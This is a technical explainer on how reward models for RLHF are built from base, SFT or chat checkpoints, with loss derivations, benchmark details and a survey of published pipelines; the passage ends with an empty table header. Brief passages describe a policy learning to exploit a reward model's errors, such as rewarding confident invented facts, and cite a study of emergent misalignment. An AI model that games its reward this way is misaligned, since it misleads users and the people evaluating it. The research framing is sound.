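# Starting a reward model from a base, supervised fine-tuned or chat checkpoint

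## How a language model is turned into a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because nobody can write a program that checks whether, for example, a reply to a tenant's question about a lease is accurate, clear and polite, but people can read two replies and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then use it to score far more answers than people could read.

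Most of this scoring takes place in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy, and usually train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

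Developers usually make a reward model by copying a language model and training the copy on preference data, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. A language model's developers save its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at several stages of training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and whoever makes a reward model has to choose one to start from. Many papers call the chosen checkpoint the "base model" whatever its stage, but "base" is also the name of one particular stage, so "starting checkpoint" is clearer.

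### Three stages of one family

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because several groups have continued its training in public.

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is the base checkpoint. It encodes a lot of knowledge, but it continues text and has not been trained to answer prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers, which produces an SFT checkpoint. More training on preferences or rewards produces the finished assistant, a chat checkpoint, which companies often release under the label "Instruct". All training after pretraining is called post-training.

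Meta published the first and last models in this chain, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training between them as SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Unless it notes otherwise, the paper describes the largest model, which has 405 billion weights, so the recipe for the 8B version may differ in detail.

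Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI began from the same Llama 3.1 8B base in *Tülu 3* and released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They ran SFT on a mixture drawn from about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. They also tested every checkpoint. The table gives two of the results, the share of precise, checkable instructions that a model follows and an average over six safety tests.

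| Checkpoint | Stage | Training after pretraining | Instructions followed (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | None | – | – |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | SFT | Example answers | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Chat | SFT, then preference pairs | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Chat | SFT, DPO, then checkable tasks | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat | Meta's own post-training | 80.6 | 75.2 |

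All five models share the same pretraining but behave quite differently. Post-training after SFT made the Tülu models better at following instructions and somewhat worse on safety. A developer can turn a copy of any of the five into a reward model, and the question is how much of these differences remains in the reward model.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model reads text one token at a time and, at each position, computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which encodes information about the text so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. The output layer is a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary (128,256 in the Llama 3 family). Multiplying the hidden state by each row gives a score for that row's token coming next.

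To make a reward model, the developer takes the output layer off and puts a single row in its place. This row is the reward head. If $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ the new row, the score is

$$s = w \cdot h,$$

that is, each entry of $h$ times the matching entry of $w$, added up. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, define their reward models this way, as a language model with a linear head that outputs one number. Some developers leave the old output layer where it is and add the head beside it, which makes no difference to the score.

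In Llama 3.1 8B, the discarded table holds about 525 million weights (128,256 times 4,096), and the new head holds 4,096. The remaining seven and a half billion weights are unchanged from the starting checkpoint, so only a very small part of the reward model is new when training begins.

The network produces a hidden state at every position, and the developer must choose which one to score. In this kind of language model, each position has access only to the text up to that point, so only the last position covers the whole answer. Huang and colleagues end every answer with a special end-of-text token and use only the score at that token. Training never uses the scores at other positions, so those scores mean little. In one answer they print, the score is −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 near the end and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. They saw the same pattern, with nearly all the earlier scores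 negative, in every model they looked at.

It is easy to read the score from the wrong token. Training code pads short answers so that all answers in a batch have equal length, and Huang and colleagues read the score from the token just before the first padding token. Many developers use the end-of-text token for padding. The code would then treat an answer's real end-of-text token as padding and read the score one token too early. Huang and colleagues warn against this practice because it also makes the SFT code skip the real end-of-text token along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop.

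The readout also matters when the reward model is in use. An answer cut off at the length limit has no end-of-text token, and a score read mid-sentence is unreliable. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends scoring only at the end-of-text token and giving a fixed penalty to answers that run too long.

### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The standard way to learn from them comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. Their model treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that the first answer wins. If the chosen answer scores $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$, the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is

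$$p = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}}.$$

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log p = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}\right).$$

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so $p = 1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labellers had preferred the other answer, the model would have given their choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17. Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, which is the loss of a reward model before it has learned anything.

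The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score can't be interpreted on its own, and the raw scores of two separate reward models can't be meaningfully compared.

Some starting checkpoints have already been trained with a loss of this form. DPO uses the same formula but replaces $w \cdot h$ with a constant times the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and a frozen reference copy assign to the answer. A reward model that starts from the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint therefore has weights already fitted to preference pairs, perhaps the same pairs it will be trained on, although the new head cannot use that fit directly.

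### What the gradients change

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient of the loss gives that direction. For a single pair the gradients are short enough to derive by hand. Write $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the hidden states at the last token of the chosen and the rejected answer. The difference in scores is $\Delta = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-p)$. The chain rule then gives

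$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,(h_c - h_r), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_c} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_r} = (1-p)\,w.$$

The factor $1-p$ measures how wrong the prediction was. It is 0.31 in the worked pair and close to zero for a pair that the model orders correctly with confidence, so the pairs that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong have the most effect on training.

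Gradient descent on the head moves $w$ along $h_c - h_r$, the vector from the rejected answer's hidden state to the chosen one's. If the squared length of that vector is 10 and the step size is 0.1, one step on the head raises the score difference $\Delta$ by $0.1 \times 0.31 \times 10 = 0.31$, from 0.8 to 1.11. The probability rises from 0.69 to 0.75, and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.28. This step uses only differences already present in the hidden states.

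The rest of the network affects the loss only through $h_c$ and $h_r$, so the only gradient it receives is, up to sign, $w$ scaled by $1-p$. Training pushes the chosen answer's hidden state along $w$ and the rejected answer's the opposite way. The lower layers therefore learn to separate good answers from bad ones in whatever direction the head points.

If the head starts at exactly zero, every answer scores zero, every pair is a tie, and the lower layers receive no gradient because $w = 0$. The first step therefore changes only the head, setting it to a multiple of the average difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states in the batch. The reward model then ranks answers by how far their hidden states in the starting checkpoint lie along that direction. A quality that the checkpoint does not encode at the last token has no effect on this ranking.

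Any feature the checkpoint encodes will also affect the head if it differs consistently between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not people cared about it. In the summarization data that Huang and colleagues used, the median chosen summary is 32 tokens long and the median rejected one is 30. If the hidden state tracks length, the head's first update already slightly favors longer summaries.

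Developers often initialize the head with small random numbers. Huang and colleagues draw its entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives nearly the same rule, or zeros, for the value head, a similar layer that PPO uses to predict future reward. Large starting values in the value head lead to wild estimates and unstable training.

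For Llama 3.1 8B, each entry of such a head would typically be about 0.016 in size, but the 4,096 entries together give $w$ a length of almost exactly 1, so the head as a whole is not "near zero", as people often describe it. The lower layers therefore get a real gradient from the first step, along a random direction. The usual optimizer, a variant of Adam, also helps the lower layers change early. It rescales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a step of ordinary size. Strictly, the head learns before the rest of the network only if it starts at zero, and then only for about one step.

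Whichever checkpoint training starts from, the early updates work on the hidden states it produces, and the lower layers learn new distinctions through small changes to weights already set by pretraining and any post-training. How much these layers change depends on how long training lasts and how much data there is. Huang and colleagues trained on about 93,000 pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, combined two sets totaling about 350,000 pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues describe their dataset as small and caution that larger ones might change how some models behave.

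### What a base checkpoint lacks at the readout

Developers' code wraps a conversation in a chat template before passing it to a chat model. The template is a fixed format that labels the speaker of each message and closes each turn with a special end-of-turn token. Reward models use the same format, so in a conversation with the Llama 3.1 template, the last token, where the head computes its score, is normally the end-of-turn token. An SFT or chat checkpoint was trained on this token at the end of every turn during post-training, while a base checkpoint may never have been trained on it.

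The evidence for Llama is indirect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* introduces the header and termination tokens as part of a chat format that Meta designed for post-training. This suggests that pretraining did not use these tokens, but it doesn't show how often each one occurred there.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. It detects tokens that a model has hardly seen by examining the weights attached to each one. Land and Bartolo found that many models deliberately include untrained special tokens so that people can fine-tune the model later without changing its vocabulary. But some tokens that should have been unused, such as one for masking words, showed signs of training, probably because programming guides and code repositories mention them and the software converted those mentions into the real tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama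 3.1 8B, 556 of the 2,540 tokens they tested were under-trained, but they do not report on its chat tokens specifically. The base checkpoint most likely saw its end-of-turn token rarely or never.

Every token enters the network as its own vector, the input embedding. In models that keep the input embeddings separate from the output layer, as Llama 3 8B does, a token that never appears in pretraining gets no useful updates. Its vector stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, a routine pull on all weights towards zero. If an answer ends with such a token, a base checkpoint gets almost no information from the token itself. The hidden state at that position, where the reward is read out, can still draw on the whole answer, but the network wasn't trained in what to gather there.

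SFT teaches a chat checkpoint to produce the end-of-turn token when an answer is complete, but not to judge the answer at that token. In a conversation with a single exchange, nothing comes after the answer's end-of-turn token, so no prediction depends on the hidden state there. The model learns to use the hidden state at end-of-turn tokens from conversations with several turns and from the ends of users' messages, where it must carry earlier content into the next answer. This makes the token a better place to read a score than one the model has never seen.

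A developer can avoid the unfamiliar token by ending each answer with the end-of-text token, as Huang and colleagues do. A base checkpoint has been trained on that token because it separates documents in the pretraining data. The text after it is usually unrelated to the text before it, so pretraining does little to teach the network to summarize the preceding document at that token.

None of this is permanent, because reward training updates the embedding table and all the layers. Every preference pair contains two examples of the readout token, so the larger of the datasets above gives the network about 700,000 examples from which to learn the new token. SFT also gives a model practice in treating one stretch of text as a request and the next as a response to it, and a base checkpoint cannot learn this as easily during reward training.

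### Two benchmarks for reward models

To tell whether one starting checkpoint makes a better reward model than another, researchers mostly use two public tests.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built RewardBench, which tests reward models on prompts with two answers each, one of them better for a reason that people have verified, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct if the better one scores higher, so guessing gets 50%. The main part has 2,985 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat (358), chat with trick questions and subtle differences (456), safety (740) and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code (1,431). The original leaderboard also counts a fifth section, made of older preference test sets, at half weight. Ahrabian and colleagues average only the four categories, so their overall scores aren't directly comparable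 with the leaderboard's.

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than RewardBench in two ways. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. For each prompt, the reward model also has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that ranks the correct answer above any single wrong one 80% of the time would get only about 51% of prompts right. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

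The test has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), following precise instructions (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). Focus prompts test whether an answer stays on the question, and ties prompts have several equally correct answers. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts together carry as much weight as the 495 focus prompts, and a large change in the ties score can move a model's overall score by several points. The website of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, lists the paper under another name, *RewardEval*.

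## What published pipelines started from, and the reasons they gave

Three OpenAI papers published between 2019 and 2022 adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, and each started its reward models from a different kind of checkpoint. Most developers have since moved to finished chat models. Their papers often mention the choice in only half a sentence, and sometimes the reward model's name is the only clue to it. Few report trying another starting point.

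### A base checkpoint, then a fine-tuned one

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs. About 5,000 of these choices were enough for a style task, and the team used up to 60,000 for summarization.

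"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) built its reward model by adding a randomly initialized head to a copy of the language model that the policy also started from. The paper's stated reason is that the reward model needs to understand language. This favors a pretrained network over an untrained one but doesn't favor any particular stage, and there was no chat version of GPT-2 to consider in 2019. For the style tasks, the team had first trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of books, but not on example answers, and the reward models started from that checkpoint.

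The team tried using one network with two outputs as both reward model and policy, since both began as copies of GPT-2. This would have saved computation, and the team hoped it would also keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit its mistakes. Several attempts failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples, while the policy trained on two million outputs. Keeping the shared network good at both jobs meant passing over the labels many times, which made the reward model overfit. The team went back to two separate copies.

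The next OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), started its reward models one stage later, from an SFT checkpoint. It deals only with summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and uses models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. The team fine-tuned each model on roughly 117,000 posts paired with summaries. The resulting SFT checkpoint wrote the first summaries for labellers to compare, and both the policy and the reward model started from it. The paper's description of the reward models gives no reason for this choice. In both projects, though, the reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy.

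Starting from the SFT checkpoint has a practical advantage, even if nobody planned it. The checkpoint had already been trained on many Reddit posts followed by summaries, which is the kind of text the reward model has to score. A base checkpoint would have had to learn the task and the labellers' preferences at the same time.

To test the effects of model size and amount of data, the team trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion weights, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

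They also trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the best, because the order of the data and the random starting values of the head affected the results. If a developer trains one reward model from each of two checkpoints and sees a small difference, it may therefore be due to the seeds. Later reports that one starting checkpoint "worked better" rarely include the number of runs.

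### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The team trained a policy from each of three GPT-3 models, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, gives two different starting points for the reward model. In the main text, it starts from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which had learned from labellers' example answers. People usually repeat this version. According to the appendix, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets. These were standard tests of language understanding, such as BoolQ and RACE (answering questions about a passage) and Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers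 to). The final reward model therefore started from neither a base checkpoint nor the SFT checkpoint.

Ouyang and colleagues started their reward model from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public NLP datasets, "mostly for historical reasons," and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. Theirs is one of the few published comparisons of training stages from this period, but they give no numbers and don't specify whether "similar" refers to the reward model's accuracy or to the policies trained with it.

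The result is plausible because there was so much preference data. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the training set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. Reward training on that much data can probably make up for much of what a starting checkpoint lacks. The SFT step also used only about 13,000 prompts, so the SFT model was still fairly close to GPT-3.

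Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and compared these models with their SFT model on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Both did slightly worse as assistants than the SFT model. Yet a reward model that started from a GPT-3 tuned on public language tasks did about as well as one that started from the SFT model. The comparison is loose because the datasets and model sizes differ, but it suggests that a weaker assistant can be an equally good starting point for a reward model.

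Ouyang and colleagues also used reward model scores to decide which SFT models to keep, because these scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Some reward model therefore had to exist before the final SFT models did. This may be part of the history they mention, though they don't say so.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (InstructGPT) used a single reward model with 6 billion weights for policies of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion weights might have reached a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This made it less suitable for initializing the value function, the second network that PPO needs. Using that size for both networks would also have greatly increased the compute and memory PPO required. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model trained stably over a wide range of learning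 rates and led to equally strong policies.

InstructGPT used one reward model for policies of three different sizes, so it could match at most one of them. The reward model was about 29 times smaller than the largest policy. It could not have started as a copy of that policy from any stage of training, and it almost certainly encoded fewer facts.

### Anthropic and Llama 2

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic started from a base checkpoint and trained it on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training it on human feedback. Askell, Bai and colleagues had studied this "preference model pre-training" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) as a way to need fewer human comparisons.

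Meta trained two reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model may struggle when the two goals conflict. It started both from chat checkpoints and changed only the output layer, replacing it with a reward head.

Their reason is that the reward model should have the same information as the chat model. Otherwise, they argue, it could give high scores to hallucinations (invented facts).

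The paper does not explain how this would happen, but it could work as follows. Suppose the chat model writes two biographies of a minor composer, one accurate and one with invented dates. A reward model that knows nothing about the composer can only score how convincing each biography sounds. If the one with invented dates is more detailed, it may score higher, and the policy then learns that confident detail is rewarded.

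Shared knowledge is a good reason to take the reward model from the same family as the policy, and probably at the same size. It is a weaker reason to prefer a chat checkpoint to a base one, because the Llama 2 paper attributes that knowledge to pretraining, which both checkpoints share. Llama 2's supervised fine-tuning used 27,540 examples, which is tiny next to the pretraining data and is unlikely to have added many facts. A reward model started from the Llama 2 base would have nearly all the chat model's knowledge.

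InstructGPT worked well with a much smaller reward model, and its policies invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 did (21% of the time against 41%). But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as summarization, where all the facts are in the prompt and a reward model can check an answer without knowing anything else. The figures therefore do not test Llama 2's concern, which is about questions whose answers the model has to remember.

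The Llama 2 developers tried different mixtures of data for their reward models, added a margin to the loss so that clear preferences counted for more, and trained models of several sizes on growing amounts of data. The paper's section on reward modelling does not compare starting checkpoints. Meta had more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own, and accuracy was still rising with more data, so the developers could improve their reward models by collecting more data without revisiting the starting checkpoint.

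### Open reward models after Llama 2

Open projects have largely followed Llama 2 in starting from chat checkpoints. The Starling reward models, for example, started from Llama 2 Chat and Yi-Chat. Llama 3 then became the usual starting point. According to Ahrabian and colleagues, more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 started from a version of Llama 3.

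Llama was still the most common family in 2025. Malik and colleagues list 21 top models on RewardBench 2. Fifteen are ordinary reward models and six are language models acting as judges. Judging by their names, eight of the 15 reward models descend from Llama, four from Google's Gemma 2 and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. The name of the remaining one, from Databricks, doesn't indicate its parent.

These names usually don't show which stage of checkpoint the reward model started from. For example, the name of the highest-scoring model on the list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gives the family and size, but it fits both Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no post-training, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has been fully post-trained. Only two of the 15 names contain the word "Instruct", and both belong to reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Anyone who wants to compare stages using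 leaderboard entries has to look up each model's parent.

Some entries on the older leaderboard, *RewardBench* (2024), have no separate starting point because they are language models trained with DPO. DPO already implies a score for every answer, so such a model can act as a reward model without a reward head or further training.

NVIDIA's researchers are unusual in having published which training stage they preferred to start from. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which they call their "base model". Their group's previous reward models had started from Llama 3 70B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron 4 340B. They report that, in initial exploration, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did better than both of these and Llama 3.1 70B, the base checkpoint of the same model.

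Only the last of these comparisons isolates the effect of the checkpoint's training stage. Llama 3 70B belongs to an earlier release, and Nemotron is a different model almost five times the size. Wang and colleagues give no figures for these early trials, and the published scores don't isolate the stage either. The older Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8 on RewardBench, and a new one that used the same rating method scored 92.4, but the new one started from a checkpoint that was both newer and further along in post-training.

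The amount of data may partly explain why NVIDIA saw a difference where OpenAI saw none. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 preference pairs, at least 30 times fewer than OpenAI used for InstructGPT. With so few pairs, a reward model has to rely more on what its starting checkpoint can already do. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had also been through far more extensive post-training than OpenAI's SFT models of 2022. Either explanation would fit both reports, and there is no way to choose between them without numbers from the two teams.

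Wang and colleagues also tried a starting point that resembles Anthropic's. They first trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness ratings that people had given to single answers, on a scale from 0 to 4, and then trained it further on preference pairs. They expected this to work better than starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with a new head, because that model has a high loss at the beginning of training. Starting from the ratings model raised RewardBench scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points with each of the three versions of the loss they tried, and produced their best model. In their results table, they describe the reward models that skipped this step as trained "from scratch", although those also began from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

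The preference data can matter more than the starting checkpoint. Wang and colleagues note that reward models started from Llama 3 70B scored no higher than 60% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions after training on any of three older preference datasets. With the same starting checkpoint and the HelpSteer2 data, the score was above 80%. Starting from a chat checkpoint does not make up for noisy labels either. Another group had found that Llama 2 7B Chat performed close to chance on the same questions after training on either of two popular datasets. Since better data could raise scores by 20 points, it is understandable that developers gave the starting checkpoint little attention.

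The Allen Institute for AI tested different starting checkpoints. Its Tülu 3 recipe does not use a reward model, but for RewardBench 2 Malik and colleagues trained their own with the institute's Open Instruct software. They varied the starting checkpoint, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The checkpoints included the 8B and 70B versions of both Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3, as well as Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

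Malik and colleagues picked strong open models that many existing reward models already used. This is sensible for studying common practice, but it also shows how a default persists. Developers start from Llama Instruct because earlier good reward models did, and base checkpoints are left out of the comparison.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) even defines a reward model as one trained on top of an instruction-tuned (chat) model. The study tests whether reward models develop emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data produces bad behavior far outside that data, and whether they are more vulnerable to it than language models. Its reward models and the language models it compares them with all start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen3 8B and train on the same 1,000 preference pairs. The clear purpose of sharing starting checkpoints is to rule them out as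 the cause of any difference between the two kinds of model.

The table sets out these choices. "None reported" means that the paper's account of its reward models does not mention trying another start.

| Pipeline | Year | Starting checkpoint | Reason for the choice | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | GPT-2 (774 million weights), base; trained further on books for the style tasks | A reward model needs to understand language | One network shared with the policy, which overfitted |
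| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | SFT, 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights | None given | None reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-3 (6 billion weights), fine-tuned on nine public datasets | History of the project | GPT-3 base and SFT, with similar results |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Base, then trained on public comparisons | Fewer human labels needed | Askell and colleagues studied the extra stage |
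| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Chat | The reward model should know what the chat model knows | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Did best in early trials | Llama 3.1 70B base, Llama 3 70B, Nemotron 4 340B |
| Malik and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Qwen 2.5 Instruct models | Strong models that other reward models use | Several, as a planned experiment |
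| *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* | 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | Same start as the language models in the comparison | Two families, both instruction-tuned |

### Starting again in later rounds

Developers who train in rounds can choose a starting checkpoint for the reward model more than once. After the first round, the improved policy's answers differ from those the reward model learned to score, so developers collect new comparisons and train another reward model. This second model could start from the original checkpoint, the first reward model or the improved policy.

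Ziegler and colleagues always started the reward model from the original language model. In their main summarization runs, they collected labels while the policy was training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, they added a new random head to the original model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. This was practical because they never had more than 60,000 labels. Restarting also discarded any mistakes in the previous reward model's weights, although the labels behind those mistakes stayed in the data.

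The Llama 2 developers say only that their reward models started from "pretrained chat model checkpoints", which could mean the SFT model or any of its successors. They received new comparisons every week and produced five successive versions of the chat model by reinforcement learning. They found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's answers move away from those in the reward model's training data, so before each new round they gathered comparisons of answers from the latest chat models.

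Malik and colleagues point out that later rounds can start from an improved policy, citing Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 3. By Llama 2's argument this is the natural choice, because a reward model copied from the newest policy best matches that policy's knowledge. However, the improved policy has already been trained for a round to score well on an earlier reward model, and the new reward model may inherit the tendencies that this training produced.

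A policy can also lose abilities between rounds. The third reinforcement-learning version of Llama 2 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, which the developers attributed to training it only on samples from the previous version. A reward model that started from this version might have been a slightly worse judge of poems. None of the papers in the table reports an experiment comparing a fresh start with a start from the latest policy.

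### Reward models that write a judgement first

Some reward models keep the language model's output layer instead of adding a reward head. The developer asks the model to compare two answers or grade one, and it writes an explanation followed by a choice or a score. It must be able to follow such requests, so a base checkpoint is a much less convenient starting point for this kind of model.

The simplest approach is to use a finished chat model as the reward model without further training. Malik and colleagues tested general-purpose assistants such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 this way on RewardBench 2. They prompted the models either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer separately, and reported whichever method worked better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, which put both among the leading entries, though neither had any reward training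 for the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also trained a judge. They started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the same checkpoint as for their other reward models, and fine-tuned it to write a justification, based on the reasons annotators had given for their preferences, and then name the better answer. The checkpoint scored 84.0 on RewardBench as a judge before this training and 88.1 after it. The group's best model with a reward head, trained from the same checkpoint and underlying data, scored 94.1.

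Wang and colleagues found that writing justifications lowered the model's score. A version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Most of the gap came from questions on mathematics and code, where the version with full justifications scored 84.9 and the one without them 90.9. The team also tried other changes, such as using fewer justifications for each pair and leaving out copies of the data with the two answers swapped. All of these experiments started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so they show the effect of the form of judgement but not of the starting checkpoint.

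This result comes from imitating people's explanations, and it may not hold for models that learn to reason at length before answering. Two other judges in the same comparison, Skywork-Critic and one from Salesforce, scored 93.3 and 92.7. Going by their names, both are also built on Llama 3.1 70B.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from a pretrained base and fine-tunes it on two sets of examples together. One set contains ordinary instructions with answers written by people. The other contains requests to evaluate an answer, each paired with a written justification and a score out of five, based on criteria such as relevance, clarity and expertise. The judging examples are optional, because a model trained only on the ordinary instructions can already act as a judge, but adding them made it a better judge.

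The method turns a base checkpoint into an SFT checkpoint that can both answer and judge. Because one model does both jobs, the judge has the same knowledge as the model that wrote the answers. Llama 2's developers started their reward models from chat checkpoints to get the same match.

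## Accuracy from different starting checkpoints

Most reward-model pipelines were built without comparing starting checkpoints, but Ahrabian and colleagues and Malik and colleagues have each published a comparison. Each group took several checkpoints descended from Llama 3.1 8B, gave them the same kind of reward training and scored the results on a public benchmark. In both studies, reward models trained from the base checkpoint scored lowest on average. Each training stage after supervised fine-tuning made the checkpoint a worse start in one study, but those stages made almost no difference in the other. The studies also used different data, losses, benchmarks and ways of choosing the best run, so the cause of the disagreement isn't obvious.

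### A small set of human ratings

Ahrabian and colleagues compared six checkpoints: the Llama 3.1 8B base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the three Tülu 3 checkpoints (after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning) and Hermes 3, an assistant that Nous Research built from the same base with SFT and DPO.

The training data came from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), for which annotators rated 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. They gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 20,300 of the answers are for training and the rest for validation.

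With ratings instead of preference pairs, a developer can replace the Bradley-Terry loss with regression. The reward head has five rows instead of one, so it predicts a rating $\hat{y}_i$ for each attribute, and training minimizes the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. If annotators gave an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the squared error for that attribute is 0.64. RewardBench needs a single score per answer, so Ahrabian and colleagues added the five predictions together with weights:

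$$s = v_1\hat{y}_1 + v_2\hat{y}_2 + \dots + v_5\hat{y}_5.$$

They tried weights in steps of 0.05 and kept the combination that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. The validation pairs came from HelpSteer2-Preference, in which Wang and colleagues collected direct preferences between the same answers. That set has 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

The table below shows regression models, trained for two epochs (passes over the data) on HelpSteer2. Ahrabian and colleagues don't name the training method in their table of post-training stages, but its scores for the Tülu and Llama Instruct checkpoints match their full regression results exactly. They are also 14 to 23 points higher than the scores of the Bradley-Terry reward models the team trained for one epoch on the 6,766 training pairs.

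| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
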